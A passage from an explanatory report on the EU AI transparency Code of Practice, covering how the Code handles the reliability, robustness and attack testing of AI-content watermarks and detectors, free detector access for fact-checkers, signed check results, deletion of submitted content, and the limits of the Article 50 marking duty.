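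The Code treats reliability and robustness as separate requirements. For reliability, signatories must measure error rates on unaltered content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. The samples must include both the signatories' own marked output and other content, and as far as possible should not come from the data used to develop the system. This resembles the requirement for fresh posts and genuine controls, but the Code doesn't set a maximum error rate.

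The methods must survive ordinary processing, such as recompression, cropping, resizing, screenshots, and printing and scanning. A signatory would now have to address failures like those of Meta's checker on cropped pictures, as far as technically feasible. Signatories must also assess malicious behaviour, including attempts to remove a mark, copy it onto other content or regenerate the content without it. Copying a mark onto a genuine picture is a form of reversal attack.

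However, each signatory chooses which attacks count as plausible, runs the test and reports the result. Regulators can demand the documentation, but inviting independent experts or a red team is optional. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against internal ones and industry best practice. This arrangement is understandable in a young field, but two signatories could both report good results after facing very different attacks. The Code encourages companies to help build public benchmarks, which would reduce the problem.

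**Access for fact-checkers.** The Code requires signatories to give news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations free access to their detection tools, with no limit on the number of requests. It also encourages rate limits to prevent attacks. A company can do both by limiting requests from everyone except organisations whose identity it has checked. An adversary who passed as a researcher would then have unlimited attempts to fool the detector, so the test should include the identity check. Free, unlimited access also lets outsiders run large tests, which the limit on Hive's free page prevented.

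Two smaller rules address problems from the previous section. Users can download a digitally signed result with a hash of the submitted file and the time of the check, which is much harder to forge than a screenshot of a heatmap. Companies must also delete submitted content immediately after the check, with limited exceptions such as feedback users choose to give. Deletion protects journalists' sources but leaves companies with fewer real failures to study, so they need users to report errors and agree to share the files.

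**Forensic detection.** The Code makes forensic detection optional because its drafters judged that, when it was published, forensic methods weren't mature enough to meet the quality requirements of Article 50. A company that offers forensic detection anyway may restrict the results to verified experts. The experiments on compressed and deliberately altered pictures support the drafters' judgement, but pictures from generators that add no marks still have to be detected without them.

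The marking and detection duties in Article 50 bind providers of generative AI systems, whether or not they sign the Code. Separate duties require deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), signing doesn't guarantee compliance, and companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. Companies that sell detection tools can sign voluntarily. The marking duty doesn't apply to a fake-news detection service that only judges other people's posts, because it doesn't generate the content. Such a service could meet none of the Code's testing requirements without breaching that duty.

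The rules also do not cover whether a caption is true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude short outputs such as image captions from the marking duty, so an AI system can write a false caption without marking it. The photograph of the Brisbane flood contains nothing made by AI, so a checker could meet every requirement in the Code and correctly report that it found no AI mark, without checking the claim about Houston.
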